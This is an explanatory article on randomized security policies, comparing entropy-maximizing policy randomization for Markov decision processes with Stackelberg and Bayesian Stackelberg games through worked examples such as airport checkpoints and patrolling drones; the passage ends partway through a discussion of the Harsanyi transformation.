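# Randomized security against adversaries who cannot be modelled: policy randomization compared with Bayesian and Stackelberg games

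## The defender's problem and the concepts it needs

Randomized security means choosing patrols, inspections or checkpoints by chance, at odds the defender has set, so that an adversary who studies the defence cannot tell where it will be weak on a given day. It matters wherever a defender has fewer guards than places to guard. The theory comes mostly from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Game theory usually starts from what each side wants, but a defender often does not know what an attacker wants and may not even know what the attacker can do. Methods for setting the odds differ mainly in how they deal with this missing information.

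Los Angeles International Airport is the best-known case. In 2007 its police had too few officers to run a checkpoint on each of the six inbound roads, Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Lo in *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. They worried most about a vehicle bomb. If they could staff two checkpoints between 8 and 11 in the morning, they might cover roads 1 and 2 on Monday, roads 1 and 3 on Tuesday, and so on through the week, as in the schedule that Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) sketch in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*.

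If that schedule repeats, somebody who drives past for a few weeks learns that roads 3 to 6 are open on Monday mornings and can then avoid the checkpoints. A cleverer fixed timetable would not help, because any such timetable leaves four roads open at every hour and the watcher only has to learn which four. Varying the schedule by hand is not much better, because people are poor at producing schedules without patterns. According to *Police behaving predictably* (Page, 2009), the airport's dispatchers varied the sites and times themselves before 2007, but Tambe judged that the result was not statistically random.

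### Mixed strategies and best responses

A pure strategy is one definite plan, such as "roads 1 and 3". With six roads and two checkpoints, the police have 15 pure strategies, one for each pair of roads. Pita, Jain and colleagues model the airport's choices this way in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, and let the adversary attack any one road or stay away. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Each morning the police draw a pair of roads according to this distribution. Each road appears in five of the 15 pairs, so if all pairs are equally likely, its coverage probability, the chance that it has a checkpoint when an attack comes, is 1/3.

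The adversary's best response is whatever action gives it the highest expected payoff against the defender's mixed strategy. Suppose an attacker values a successful attack on road 1 at 2 and on any other road at 1, and gets nothing if a checkpoint stops it. If the police cover each road with probability 1/3, the attacker expects 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 from road 1 and 2/3 from each of the others, so it attacks road 1. The police would do better to cover that road more often, provided they know how the attacker values it. The attacker doesn't need to randomize, because once the defender's probabilities are fixed, some single target is always at least as good for it as any mixture of targets.

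### Why it can pay to commit first

A defender whose checkpoints stand in plain view has to move first. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) responds knowing it. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, use a small abstract game to show that moving first can be an advantage. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

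| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Second row | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should take the first row, which pays it 1 more than the second whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it takes the left column for a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 2. These choices form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

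If the leader openly commits to the second row, the follower does better by choosing right (2 against 0), and the leader gets 3. The commitment has to be binding because, if the follower chooses right, the leader would prefer to switch back to the first row and get 4, and a follower who expected that would choose left. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, therefore assumes that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before acting.

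The leader does better still by committing to a mixture. If it plays each row half the time, the follower expects 1/2 from the left column and 1 from the right, so it chooses right and the leader averages 3.5. Paruchuri and colleagues stop at that figure, but a different mix does better. Let *p* be the probability of the first row. The follower expects *p* from the left column and 2(1 − *p*) from the right, so the right column is a best response as long as *p* is no more than 2/3. In that range, the leader's expected payoff is 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*, which grows with *p*. If *p* is above 2/3, the follower switches to the left column and the leader gets only 1 + *p*, which is never more than 2. The leader's best choice is therefore *p* = 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 11/3, or about 3.67.

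At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent between the columns, and the figure of 11/3 depends on its choosing the one the leader prefers. The usual solution concept for these games makes that assumption. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the leader picks the commitment that is best for it when the follower responds optimally and breaks ties in the leader's favour. In symbols, with *x* for the leader's mixed strategy, *y* for the follower's reply, BR(*x*) for the set of best responses to *x*, and *u* for the leader's payoff, the leader obtains

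max over *x* of [ max over *y* in BR(*x*) of *u*(*x*, *y*) ].

The inner maximum assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The standard defence of this seemingly optimistic assumption, which An and Tambe give in *Game Theory for Security*, is that an infinitesimal change to the leader's strategy is enough to make the follower strictly prefer that choice. In the example, *p* = 0.66 gives the follower 0.68 on the right and 0.66 on the left, so it strictly prefers the right, and the leader still gets 3.66.

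That defence protects the leader's payoff better than it protects the strategy. If the follower at *p* = 2/3 goes left instead, which costs it nothing, the leader gets 5/3, less than it would have had with no commitment. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this fragility is typical. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a pure strategy or a mixture at which the follower has another best response that hurts the leader. As in the example, the leader's payoff for any one reply is linear in the odds, so a leader who gains by shifting them will keep shifting until the follower is about to switch replies. Backing off slightly restores nearly all the payoff, but a slightly careless follower, who gives up 0.02 by going left at *p* =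 0.66, still reduces the leader's payoff to 1.66. Bulinski and colleagues also note that the problem cannot arise in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

All of this assumes that the follower knows the odds but not the day's draw. Suppose the leader in the example kept *p* = 2/3 but the follower saw each row before choosing a column. The follower would go left on the first row and right on the second, and the leader would average 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 7/3, which is worse than the 3 it gets from committing to the second row. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general reason, for a defender choosing which links of a network to monitor: once the attacker sees the actual configuration, a mixture is worth only an average of what the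 pure configurations are worth, which cannot be more than the best of them is worth. Randomizing a checkpoint rota is therefore useful only if the police keep each day's draw secret.

Leading is safe under the model's assumptions. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those it could get in simultaneous play. Real attackers, however, may not be able to learn the odds. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) acknowledges that its attackers probably cannot, but keeps the assumption that they can because planning for a stronger attacker is more cautious.

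### Entropy and policies

A defender who cannot say what its adversary wants has no follower's payoffs to put in the table, and cannot work out a best response. It can still measure how unpredictable its own behaviour is. The usual measure is Shannon's entropy. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

which gives the answer in bits. A patrol that visits either of two sites with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If it visits one of them nine days in ten, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If it always visits the same one, the entropy is zero. Payoffs do not enter the formula anywhere. In the commitment game the best mixture, two thirds to one third, has an entropy of 0.92 bits and pays 3.67, while the even mixture has the full 1 bit and pays 3.5.

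Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, nevertheless make entropy the thing to maximize when the adversary is a blank. They work with patrols that make many decisions in a row, each affecting the next, and for these they use a Markov decision process. It has four ingredients:

- states, such as the position of a surveillance drone;
- actions available in each state, such as the directions it can fly;
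- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
- a reward for each action in each state, such as the amount of ground surveyed.

A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. It is the counterpart of a mixed strategy for a task that unfolds over time. If the defender maximizes only expected reward, the standard calculation returns a policy in which every probability is 0 or 1. The drone then does the same thing whenever it is in the same state, and anyone who has watched it for long enough knows where it will go. The defender therefore has to require randomness separately, which usually lowers the expected reward from the task.

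### What a defender may know

The approaches to the problem start from different information.

| What the defender knows | Approach | What the defender looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about attacks, only the rewards of its own task | Policy randomization | The most random policy whose expected reward stays above a set threshold |
| Its own loss at each target | Maximin strategy | The mixture whose worst possible outcome is best |
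| Ranges for the adversary's payoffs | Robust methods, among them the minimax regret strategy | For minimax regret, the mixture with the smallest worst-case shortfall from what the defender could have had by knowing the adversary |
| A list of adversary types with probabilities | Bayesian Stackelberg game | The commitment with the highest expected payoff over the types |
| A record of past attacks | Learning | A strategy that the defender revises as attacks come in |

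Even the top row involves some assumptions. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues do not specify the adversary's payoffs or possible actions, but they make two worst-case assumptions, that the adversary knows the defender's policy and that it can tell what state the defender is in.

A defender can compute the maximin strategy without knowing the adversary's motives, but the commitment game shows that ignoring them can lower the defender's payoff. A leader who knows only its own payoffs has to guard against the left column, where it gets 1 + *p*, so it does best to play the first row every time and be sure of 2. If it also knows the follower's payoffs, it can get 11/3. This gap disappears in a zero-sum game because, as Conitzer explains, the maximin strategy is then also the best commitment. A defender who knows only its own losses is therefore at no disadvantage if the attacker aims purely to inflict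 them, but attackers often have other aims. The drone study gives the example of an attacker who cares mainly about wrecking infrastructure, facing a defender who cares mainly about civilian lives.

In *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, the researchers behind both policy randomization and a leading method for Bayesian games, recommend policy randomization when the defender has no model of the adversary and the Bayesian method when the defender has a "partial" one. "Partial" understates what the Bayesian method requires. The defender must know the actions and payoffs of every type of adversary and the probability of meeting each, and lacks only the knowledge of which type it faces on a given day. At the Los Angeles airport, the types included serious terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, and someone had to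 put numbers on what each of them wanted. James Butts, an executive of the agency that runs the airport, told Page that the program was only as good as the assumptions built into it.

Records of past attacks could replace some of that guesswork where attacks are common. An and Tambe suggest mining databases of reported crime to learn where and when to patrol and what kinds of offender to expect. Such data are plentiful for burglary in a city, but an airport may have records of only a few foiled plots.

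### A two-target example

One small case is enough to compare all five approaches. A patrol protects two targets, guarding target A with probability *c* and target B with probability 1 − *c*, and the adversary attacks one of them. An attack on the guarded target gives both sides a payoff of zero, while an attack on the unguarded target succeeds and gives the payoffs below.

| | Target A | Target B |
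|---|---|---|
| Probability that the patrol is there | *c* | 1 − *c* |
| Defender's loss from a successful attack | 3 | 1 |
| Gain to an adversary of type X | 1 | 4 |
| Gain to an adversary of type Y | 3 | 1 |

This is a security game in the usual sense, as set out in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), because the payoffs depend only on which target the adversary attacks and whether the defender has covered it. An attack on A succeeds when the patrol is at B, so the defender loses 3(1 − *c*) on average. The average loss from an attack on B is *c*. Type X expects 1 − *c* from attacking A and 4*c* from attacking B. Type Y expects 3(1 − *c*) and *c*, which equal the defender's losses, so the game against Y alone is zero-sum. Type X values B more than A, although losing B harms the defender less.

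The defender chooses one number, *c*, and can use only as much of the table as it knows. With no model of attacks, it has only the first row and needs a separate measure of how well each value of *c* serves its ordinary duties. If it knows its own losses, it also has the second row. If it has ranges for the adversary's values, it might know that A is worth between 1 and 3 to the adversary, and B between 1 and 4. In the Bayesian game, it has the whole table and a probability that the adversary is of type X. A defender with only a record of attacks knows which target the adversary chose in each past attack and has to infer the rest.

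## Randomizing with no model of the adversary

Paruchuri and colleagues' 2006 paper on policy randomization covers the case of a defender who has only the first row of the two-target table. Its main example is a drone surveying a region in a humanitarian crisis. Someone on the ground may want to jam the drone's sensors, shoot it down or attack nearby food convoys. The drone's operators can neither list all the possibilities nor guess what each is worth to an attacker.

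### The case for maximum randomness

All of these attacks are easier for someone who knows where the drone will go next. Operators who make its next move hard to predict therefore get some protection against each attack without having to identify any of them. The randomness makes the survey worse, but the operators can measure that loss and so decide how much of it to accept.

Paruchuri and colleagues assume an adversary who knows both the policy and the drone's state, so their method does not rely on keeping either secret. The adversary may have learned the policy through long observation or espionage. If the drone has only an estimate of its own state, the adversary can approximate that estimate, for instance by eavesdropping on the drone's sensors. The adversary lacks only the result of the next random draw. Paruchuri and colleagues argue that a weaker adversary can only leave the defender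 safer.

The argument for entropy is based on a guessing game. The adversary knows the policy and the state, and tries to identify the drone's action by asking yes-no questions, which Paruchuri and colleagues call probes. Shannon showed that the average number of probes needed is at least the entropy of the action in bits. For example, an action with 2 bits of entropy takes at least two probes on average to identify, however the adversary chooses its questions. Raising the entropy of the drone's actions raises this lower bound for any adversary.

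### The program

Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times during a patrol that the drone is in state *s* and takes action *a*. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for doing so, *p*(*s*, *a*, *j*) the probability that it leads to state *j*, and α*ⱼ* the number of times the patrol starts in state *j*. Operators who care only about the survey solve a linear program:

maximize Σ*ₛ* Σ*ₐ* *r*(*s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*)

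subject to Σ*ₐ* *x*(*j*, *a*) − Σ*ₛ* Σ*ₐ* *p*(*s*, *a*, *j*) *x*(*s*, *a*) = α*ⱼ* for every state *j*, and *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0.

Under these equations, the drone acts in each state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. Dividing *x*(*s*, *a*) by *X*(*s*), the total number of visits to *s*, gives π(*s*, *a*), the probability of action *a* in that state. This standard calculation returns a deterministic policy.

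To measure the randomness of a whole policy, Paruchuri and colleagues define its weighted entropy. They take the entropy of the action in each state, multiply it by the number of visits, and add up the results:

*H*_W(*x*) = −(1 / Σ*ⱼ* α*ⱼ*) Σ*ₛ* Σ*ₐ* *x*(*s*, *a*) log [*x*(*s*, *a*) / *X*(*s*)].

They also consider an additive entropy, *H*_A, which counts every state once, however often the drone visits it. Their exact method maximizes *H*_W subject to the same bookkeeping equations and the constraint that the expected reward is at least a threshold, *E*_min. If the operators set *E*_min at the highest achievable reward, *E*\*, they get the most random of the optimal policies. Lowering *E*_min allows more randomness, until the threshold no longer restricts the choice of policy.

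Weighted entropy grows with both the number of random decisions and the uncertainty of each, so choosing evenly among actions does not always maximize it. Suppose a drone can either fly straight home or go to a junction with two exits. If it chooses evenly each time, its weighted entropy is 1.5 bits, with 1 bit from the first choice and half a bit from the second, which it faces half the time. Going to the junction two times in three raises the total to 1.58 bits. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018) make this point with a similar example in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. Uniform choice does maximize entropy if every state offers the same number of actions and the patrol has a fixed number of moves.

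They also show that total entropy may have no maximum. Suppose a drone either hovers at each step, with probability 0.99, or leaves for good. Each decision has only 0.08 bits of entropy, but the drone makes 100 of them on average, so the total is about 8 bits. A drone that is less likely to leave has even higher total entropy, although an adversary who always guesses "hover" will almost always be right. In such cases the operators have to limit the expected length of the patrol.

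### The exact problem is easier than its inventors thought

Paruchuri and colleagues did not recommend their exact program. They stated that *H*_W is "neither convex nor concave" in *x*, so there is no guarantee of finding even a locally optimal solution in reasonable time. When they restated the method in 2009, they attributed the difficulty to the probabilities, which are ratios of visit frequencies. If *H*_W were concave, any local maximum under these linear constraints would also be global, and standard methods could approximate it as closely as the operators like in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

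The claim is wrong, as a short proof shows. The log-sum inequality states that, for non-negative numbers,

*a*₁ log(*a*₁/*b*₁) + *a*₂ log(*a*₂/*b*₂) ≥ (*a*₁ + *a*₂) log[(*a*₁ + *a*₂)/(*b*₁ + *b*₂)].

Take any two sets of visit frequencies, *x* and *y*, that satisfy the constraints, and let *z* = λ*x* + (1 − λ)*y* be a mixture of them. Write *X*(*s*), *Y*(*s*) and *Z*(*s*) for the total visits to state *s* under each. For one state and one action, set *a*₁ = λ*x*(*s*, *a*), *b*₁ = λ*X*(*s*), *a*₂ = (1 − λ)*y*(*s*, *a*) and *b*₂ = (1 − λ)*Y*(*s*). The weights cancel inside the logarithms on the left, which leaves

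λ *x* log(*x*/*X*) + (1 − λ) *y* log(*y*/*Y*) ≥ *z* log(*z*/*Z*).

Summing this over all states and actions and reversing the sign gives *H*_W(*z*) ≥ λ*H*_W(*x*) + (1 − λ)*H*_W(*y*), which is the definition of concavity. *H*_W is concave despite the ratios because it multiplies each logarithm by a visit frequency.

The claim is correct for additive entropy, which has no such multiplier. Suppose a state offers two actions. One policy takes each action 0.1 times per patrol, while another takes the first action 1.8 times and never takes the second. The state's entropy is 1 bit under the first policy and zero under the second policy, an average of 0.5. An even mixture of the policies takes the actions 0.95 and 0.05 times, which gives an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so *H*_A is not concave. It is not convex either, because evenly mixing two policies that visit the state equally often but always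 take different actions raises the entropy from zero to 1 bit.

Later work reached the same conclusion about weighted entropy. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, studied the same function for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. They proved that its negative is convex in a different way, by showing that the gap between the function and its tangent plane is an average of relative entropies, which are never negative. They remark that the result is "not immediately obvious". Savas and colleagues explicitly challenged the 2006 claim and proved that the program is convex. Their own program measures uncertainty about the drone's next state instead of its next action, so their proof covers the 2006 program only where each action leads with certainty to a distinct next state. Neu and colleagues'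 proof and the log-sum argument need no such condition. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) also classes maximizing action entropy as a constrained convex problem.

### Two faster methods

Paruchuri and colleagues believed the exact program was intractable, so they devised two approximations that use only linear programming. Both start from a very random policy, normally the uniform one, which takes every available action with equal probability. *x̄* denotes this policy's visit frequencies, and a number β between 0 and 1 sets how much of its randomness the defender has to keep.

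The simpler method is CRLP, short for "convex combination for randomization". It maximizes reward subject to the bookkeeping equations and the condition that *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ β*x̄*(*s*, *a*) for every state and action. The solution turns out to be a plain mixture of the reward-maximizing frequencies *x*\* and the uniform policy's:

*x*_β = (1 − β)*x*\* + β*x̄*.

To prove this, write the bookkeeping equations as *Mx* = α and let *z* = *x* − β*x̄* be the visits above the required minimum, so *z* cannot be negative. Since *x̄* also satisfies the equations, *Mz* = (1 − β)α. The reward from β*x̄* is fixed, so we only need to maximize the reward from *z*. Dividing *z* by 1 − β turns this into the original reward-maximizing program, whose solution is *x*\*. The best *z* is therefore (1 − β)*x*\*, and adding back β*x̄* gives the formula.

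The expected reward falls in a straight line as β rises, so the defender can hit its threshold exactly by setting

β = (*E*\* − *E*_min) / (*E*\* − *Ē*),

where *Ē* is the uniform policy's reward. CRLP needs to solve only one linear program. Its weakness is that it sends the drone to every state at least β times as often as the uniform policy would, including places where it has little to do.

BRLP, or "binary search for randomization", drops that requirement. In any state the drone visits, each action's probability only has to be at least β times its probability under the uniform policy. With four actions and β = 0.4, for example, every action has a probability of at least 10 per cent, but the drone can still avoid unrewarding areas. The mixture formula no longer holds, so BRLP has to search for the right β. It starts with β at one half and solves a linear program, then raises β if the reward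 is above the threshold and lowers it if the reward is below. It repeats this, halving the search interval each time, until the reward is close enough to the threshold.

In one test problem with β = 0.4, CRLP's condition gave a reward of 26.29 and an entropy of 5.44, while BRLP's gave a reward of 25.57 and an entropy of 6.82. BRLP's lower reward explains only part of its extra entropy, since interpolating between CRLP's results at neighbouring values of β suggests that CRLP would have had an entropy of about 5.95 at the same reward.

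BRLP can also use a little knowledge about the adversary. If the operators know that nobody can attack the drone in some state, they can drop the randomness requirement there. CRLP cannot do this because its proof requires *x̄* to describe a complete patrol.

### An example with three routes

A patrol that chooses once among three routes provides a simple comparison of the methods. The routes earn rewards of 10, 6 and 2, and the defender requires an average of at least 8. The optimal policy always takes route 1 and earns 10, while the uniform policy earns an average of 6, so β = (10 − 8)/(10 − 6) = 1/2. CRLP therefore mixes the two policies equally, which gives the routes probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. BRLP gives the same probabilities because its condition is the same as CRLP's when there is only one state.

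A more random policy than this one also earns 8. CRLP uses routes 2 and 3 equally, although route 3 earns the defender less. In the exact solution, each route's probability is proportional to e^(η*r*), where *r* is the route's reward and the threshold determines η. Neu and colleagues derive this form for problems of this kind. Because the rewards are equally spaced, each route's probability is the same fraction *q* of the probability of the next-better route. An average reward of 8 requires 3*q*² + *q* − 1 = 0, so *q* is about 0.434 and the probabilities are about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

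| Policy | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Reward | Entropy (bits) | Average probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| CRLP and BRLP | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 8 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Exact maximum | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 8 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| Two main routes | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 8 | 1.07 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 6 | 1.58 | 1.67 |

The last column assumes that the adversary asks about the most likely route first and then, if necessary, about the next. With three routes, no other way of asking is quicker. CRLP's policy is only 0.05 bits below the exact maximum, and the adversary needs nearly as many probes against it.

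The "two main routes" policy is a bigger problem for the argument from probes. It earns the same reward as the exact maximum-entropy policy and has clearly less entropy, yet the adversary needs more probes to identify the route. This can happen because entropy sets only a lower bound on the number of probes, and raising the bound does not always raise the number. The discrepancy is limited, since the best questioning always takes less than one probe more than the entropy. Still, a defender who wanted to maximize the number of probes would not choose the policy with the most entropy. Whether forcing the adversary to use more probes prevents any harm is a separate question.

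### The single-drone experiments

Paruchuri and colleagues tested the methods on ten Markov decision processes, each representing a drone's flight over 28 to 40 regions. From any region, an action could take the drone to one of four others, and the transition probabilities and rewards were random. The highest possible weighted entropy averaged 8.89. Every method except CRLP reached it once the defender accepted about half the maximum reward. When the defender gave up no reward, the policies were deterministic.

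The figure of one half depends mostly on the test problems. The threshold has no effect once it is as low as the reward of the most random policy. That reward was apparently about half the maximum in the test problems, which used random rewards, and is 60 per cent of the maximum in the three-route example.

| Method | Speed | Weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program with *H*_W | Slowest group, and slower at high thresholds | Highest, about 10% above BRLP |
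| BRLP | About 7 times as fast as the exact program | Close to the maximum |
| CRLP | About 4 times as fast as BRLP | About 18% below BRLP |

Paruchuri and colleagues concluded that BRLP offered the best compromise. Since *H*_W is concave, the exact program's results should be true maxima, so the 10 per cent gap is a fair measure of how far BRLP falls short of the maximum. Concavity also rules out their explanation for the exact program's slowness at high thresholds, which was that a non-concave function is harder to maximize in a small region. A more likely cause is that many probabilities in that region are close to zero, where the logarithm is extremely steep.

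BRLP's speed advantage has also shrunk. Savas and colleagues compared the methods on a random problem with 200 states and five actions in each, in which a drone had to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. The 2006 exact program took at most 155 seconds, BRLP at most 92, and their own program up to 150. When the drone had to complete the task with probability 0.5, an observer needed about twice as many probes to predict its path under their program as under BRLP. Their program did better because it also uses randomness in the environment, such as wind that pushes the drone off course. This extra unpredictability hinders an adversary who is trying to predict where the drone will end up, but makes no difference to one who wants to know which way it will try to fly.

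The 2006 experiments also counted the probes an adversary would need. If *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities of the actions in a state, from the most likely to the least, the formula is

*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + … + (*n* − 1)*pₙ*₋₁ + (*n* − 1)*pₙ*.

Paruchuri and colleagues multiplied this by the number of visits to each state and added up the results. At an entropy of 8, the adversary needed about 9 probes. The number rose with entropy whether the adversary watched every state or only some. They also tested an adversary whose copy of the policy had the wrong probabilities for two actions in each state. This adversary needed at least as many probes as a fully informed one, which supports their claim that the defender is safer against weaker adversaries. The difference disappeared as the policy approached uniform, because the order of the guesses then doesn't matter.

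Paruchuri and colleagues attribute the formula to Huffman's procedure, which finds the most efficient series of yes-no questions, but the formula counts questions about one action at a time. For four equally likely actions it gives (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 probes. Huffman's procedure would need only 2, first asking whether the action is in a particular pair and then which of the two it is. The counts agree when there are three actions or fewer, or when one action dominates at each stage. The formula is right for an adversary who can only check one direction at a time, but too high for one who can ask "north or east?" It also gives one probe when an action is certain, although they correctly say that the adversary then needs none.

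### Teams that cannot talk

Randomizing is harder for a team, because members who each act at random can choose conflicting actions. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues give a small example in *Increasing Security through Communication and Policy Randomization in Multiagent Systems*. The best joint policy for two agents is to take the first action together half the time and the second action together the other half. If they cannot communicate, each has to toss its own coin, and half the time they choose different actions, which the policy never allows.

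The 2006 paper presents an algorithm called RDR ("rolling down randomization") for teams whose members do not communicate. In its example, two drones protect a food convoy from a landmine, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Each drone can shoot left, shoot right or use its sensor, which gives an unreliable reading of where the mine is. They destroy the mine only if both shoot at the correct side at the same time. Shooting at the wrong side disrupts the road, and the team receives a heavy penalty if the drones shoot at different sides. Neither drone knows what the other has sensed or done.

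RDR starts from a good deterministic plan for the pair, which another algorithm has to supply, and gives up reward in steps:

1. It fixes drone 2's policy. Drone 1 can then treat drone 2 as part of its surroundings, by adding drone 2's possible history of actions and readings to the unknown state of the world. One such extended state is "the mine is on the left, and drone 2 has used its sensor and read 'left'".
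2. Drone 1 now faces a single-agent problem, in which its state is a set of probabilities over these possibilities. RDR lowers the reward threshold by one step and uses BRLP to randomize drone 1's policy.
3. It fixes the new policy for drone 1, lowers the threshold again and randomizes drone 2's policy in the same way. The drones continue to take turns until the team has given up all the reward it was willing to lose.

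For example, if a team is willing to give up half its expected reward in two steps, drone 1 randomizes until the reward falls to 75 per cent of its starting value, and drone 2 then randomizes until it falls to 50 per cent. Each drone accounts for the other's randomness when planning its own, so they coordinate to some extent without exchanging messages.

In tests on ten versions of this problem with two time steps, a team that kept half its reward reached an entropy of 1.53 with one step of the algorithm and 2.52 with two. Most of the difference arises because only one drone can randomize when the algorithm runs for a single step. Eight steps of the algorithm raised the entropy only to 2.66 and took 7.47 seconds instead of 1.47. With three time steps, the team reached an entropy of 1.06 when it kept 90 per cent of its reward and 3.62 when it kept half. A single drone reaches maximum entropy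 when it keeps half its reward, but the team did not.

One reason is the penalty for shooting at different sides. In one version, with the threshold at 70 per cent, dividing this penalty by 12 raised the entropy from 1.87 to 2.53. As in the single-drone tests, the adversary needed more probes as entropy rose. However, these problems are very small. Each drone has three actions and two possible readings, so the number of situations it has to plan for can grow sixfold with each time step.

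In the companion paper, Paruchuri and colleagues study teams that can exchange only a few messages, which they assume the adversary cannot read. One agent chooses its action first and decides whether to use scarce bandwidth to tell its partner. If it stays silent, the partner does not know which action was chosen and so has to act with the same probabilities in every case. This condition sets products of visit frequencies equal, which makes the set of allowed policies non-convex. The proof that weighted entropy is concave does not help, because the difficulty is in the constraints.

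### What has followed

Much of the later work still maximizes randomness while guaranteeing performance, but changes what is random or what the defender is trying to hide. Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, consider patrols that never end. The total entropy of such a patrol is usually infinite, and a method that requires a finite total produces a patrol that is random at first but eventually becomes completely predictable. They instead maximize the average entropy per step, and show how to do so in polynomial time. *Random Walks with Traversal Costs* (2026) argues that this kind of entropy does not measure how much a patroller's return times vary, which may matter more to an intruder.

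In the 2006 model, the environment is random but not adversarial. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (2021) allows the environment to work against the defender, and looks for policies that guarantee minimum levels of both performance and randomness whatever the environment does. If the environment makes a move that hurts performance but leaves room for more randomness than the worst case would, the defender can act less randomly from then on to improve its performance, and still meet the randomness guarantee.

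Even when a randomized policy hides the defender's next action, it may reveal other information. For example, forest rangers who patrol where animals gather may give away where the animals are. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) prove in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* that maximizing entropy above a reward threshold does little to prevent this. They show that the resulting policy also maximizes entropy plus a positive multiple of the reward, so an observer who knows the policy's long-run behaviour can recover the defender's ranking of all possible policies. This holds for any threshold between the uniform policy's reward and the maximum.

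The three-route example shows the leak. Under the exact maximum, route 1 is 2.3 times as likely as route 2, which is 2.3 times as likely as route 3. Anyone who knows the exponential formula can infer that the two gaps in value are equal. CRLP's policy has less entropy but gives routes 2 and 3 equal probability, so it reveals only that route 1 is the favourite. Chirra and colleagues instead propose an algorithm that misleads the observer. It rewards the defender for taking some inferior paths, so that an observer will think them valuable, while still guaranteeing a minimum reward. In their experiments, it hid the true rewards better than entropy maximization did. *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting* (2026) also adds deception to randomized patrols.

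*Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) relaxes the assumption that the adversary can see the defender's state. Its eavesdropper receives only partial observations and cannot see the defender's actions. The defender tries to keep the eavesdropper uncertain about a particular secret, as measured by the secret's conditional entropy given those observations, while still earning enough reward.

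*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025), a study of robot patrols, notes that nearly all randomized patrol methods work only for a single defender. Most also require long calculations in advance, which the defender has to repeat whenever the environment changes.

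## Treating the unknown adversary as one of several known types

Most defenders know something about their possible attackers, but maximizing entropy does not use that knowledge. In the two-target example, a patrol that divides its time evenly loses 1.5 on average if the adversary attacks A and 0.5 if it attacks B. A defender who expects an attack on A should guard A more often, even though this makes the patrol less random. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender chooses how often to guard each target based on what each target is worth and what each possible attacker wants.

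In *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* (2007), Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues accept that high-entropy strategies are useful when opponents' payoffs are completely unknown. But they argue that a defender can often describe the kinds of adversary it is likely to meet, even if it cannot tell which kind it is facing. For example, robbers may differ in how much they fear capture or in which goods they want.

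### What the defender must supply

The defender has to supply its own pure strategies, such as possible patrol routes, the actions and payoffs for every type, and a prior, which is the probability that the adversary belongs to each type. These inputs come from expert opinion and historical data. The payoffs are the hardest to supply. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2011), point out that it is difficult to predict how a terrorist will weigh casualties, economic damage and media exposure when choosing a target.

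### Solving the two-target game

Let *q* be the probability that the adversary is of type X, and let *c* be the coverage of target A. For any *c*, the defender can work out which target each type will attack. Type X attacks B when 4*c* is greater than 1 − *c*, which means when *c* is above 0.2, and attacks A when *c* is below 0.2. Type Y attacks A when *c* is below 0.75 and B when it is above.

The Harsanyi transformation, devised by the economist John Harsanyi, is a standard way to turn a game with several types into an ordinary one. It replaces the possible adversaries with a single adversary whose type is decided by chance. Each of this adversary's pure strategies is a plan that covers every type, such as "attack B if I am type X and A if I am type Y". The example has four such plans. Each plan's payoffs are averages over the types, weighted by the prior.

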